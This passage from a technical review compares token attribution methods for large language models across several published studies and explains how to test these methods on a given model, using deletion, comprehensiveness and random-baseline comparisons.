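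| Jantsch and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, up to 1,000 factual prompts | Recovery minus disruption, higher is better | 8.6 | 7.4 | – | – | 8.1 |
| Walker and Ewetz | Llama 3 8B, 500 multi-step questions | Deletion, lower is better | 0.474 | – | 0.341 | 0.358 | – |
| Walker and Ewetz | Qwen 3 8B, 500 fact-listing prompts | Deletion, lower is better | 0.210 | – | 0.207 | 0.209 | – |
| *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* | GPT-J 6B, long-range word pairs | Soft comprehensiveness, higher is better | 1.87 | – | – | 1.68 | – |
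| *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* | Llama-3.1-70B, long-range word pairs | Soft comprehensiveness, higher is better | 0.13 | – | – | 1.55 | – |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Huang and Chan's deletion score measures how often the predicted label flips, so higher is better, while Walker and Ewetz measure the remaining probability. Even measures with the same name can differ. Huang and Chan's uncorrected soft comprehensiveness lies between 0.004 and 0.013 and cannot be negative, because it divides one distance by another. *HETA* reports soft comprehensiveness values from −1.48 to 10.8, so it must calculate the measure differently.

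The most consistent finding is that occlusion beats integrated gradients in deletion tests, although these tests favour occlusion. The margin ranges from more than ten times the standard error on the multi-step questions to less than one standard error on the fact-listing prompts, where the methods are effectively tied.

The ranking of integrated gradients and gradient times input differs between papers, even with the same model and reviews from the same site. Integrated gradients did better in all 11 combinations of dataset and model that Jantsch and colleagues tested with Llama, Qwen and Mistral. In Huang and Chan's deletion tests on IMDb, gradient times input did better with both models, and integrated gradients did worse than random. Jantsch and colleagues used reviews of 200 to 500 characters and measured probabilities, while Huang and Chan counted flipped labels and used only 16 integration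 steps. No experiment has isolated which difference between the set-ups changes the ranking.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Jacobian Scopes, suggest one reason for the weak results. Near the zero baseline, the inputs are unlike real text and the gradients are large, so this part of the path dominates the integral. In their example, integrated gradients gave too much credit to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". Their conclusion that the method performs poorly for large language models is too broad, because it scored much higher than gradient times input with Llama and Mistral in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues. With the two Qwen models, however, integrated gradients scored close to random on factual prompts, slightly above it for the smaller model and slightly below it for the larger one.

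ReAGent's ranking against integrated gradients also reverses across studies and models. ReAGent beat integrated gradients in seven of Walker and Ewetz's eight combinations, but lost in Huang and Chan's deletion tests when averaged over three datasets. Huang and Chan reduced its number of replacements to save time, which may have worsened its results. In *HETA*, integrated gradients beat ReAGent on two models but fell far behind it on Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama result may be unreliable because integrated gradients scored exactly 0.13 on all three datasets. Three other methods also each had the same score on all three datasets, which suggests a problem in how the experiment ran them.

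None of the four papers tested permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, so their results don't show how Shapley values compare. Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, so the papers used only open-weight models, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### How often the authors' own method wins

Each of these papers proposes a method and reports that it outperforms the alternatives on the paper's main measure. *HETA* comes first in all 18 of its main comparisons, and Jantsch and colleagues' layer-wise target propagation comes first in 10 of 12. Walker and Ewetz's addition to existing methods, which passes credit through the sentences the model has already generated, improved the score in all 80 deletion comparisons. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on all three models Huang and Chan tested, though it does not lead on sufficiency or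 deletion.

The comparisons behind such wins are rarely even, though the wins may be genuine. Grad-ELLM can combine 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number for each dataset and model using the same measure they used to compare the methods. Most of the competing methods ran with default settings. On one of the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM's lead comes entirely from a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which every method's scores were unusually large. Over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and plain attention weights average 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM. The *HETA* score includes the change in the output when a mask replaces the token, so part of the method resembles the test used to evaluate it.

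Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, also report that their method far outperforms integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They tested three fine-tuned models on 1,000 sentences from each of three datasets. But they judged the methods' word rankings against lists of important words from GPT-4.1, whose choices broadly agreed with those of two human annotators. Agreement with these lists shows that an explanation looks sensible, but doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model.

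### Running a test on one's own model

Published rankings of attribution methods disagree too much to rely on, so the methods should be tested on the model in question. The first step is to choose the output to explain, usually the log probability of the label or answer. The tokens tested should come only from the part of the prompt under study. Jantsch and colleagues remove words from the review or the supporting paragraph and leave the instructions intact, so that the effect of a damaged instruction can't be mistaken for the effect of missing evidence.

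For a model trained on masked text, the mask token is the natural substitute for a removed token, unless the model was later fine-tuned only on complete sentences. For an ordinary next-token model, it is safer to run the test twice, removing tokens in two ways that distort the text differently, such as blocking attention to a token and replacing it with a plausible word. At least one of these should differ from the substitute that the attribution method uses. If the two tests rank the attribution methods differently, neither ranking is reliable.

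Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both worth measuring at several sizes, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Larger sets can reveal words that substitute for each other. If the test uses soft masking, the average attribution score must be the same for every method.

Each result then needs a comparison with random token sets of the same size. With 20 random sets per text, the win rate is the share of them that the explanation beats. If an explanation's top five tokens lower the output more than 17 of the 20 random sets do, its win rate is 0.85. A random ranking would do at least that well in 4 of 21 cases, or 19% of the time, so one text is weak evidence. Over 200 texts, a random ranking averages 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.02, so an average of 0.55 would be clear evidence that the explanation contains some information. Testing the random sets at four sizes with both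 measures takes 160 runs per text.

Any method that avoids words such as "the" and "of" will probably beat random sets, so drawing those sets only from content words makes the comparison stricter. Occlusion is a useful second reference. If occlusion does as well as the method under test with both kinds of removal, the comparison gives no evidence that the more complicated method finds more influential tokens.
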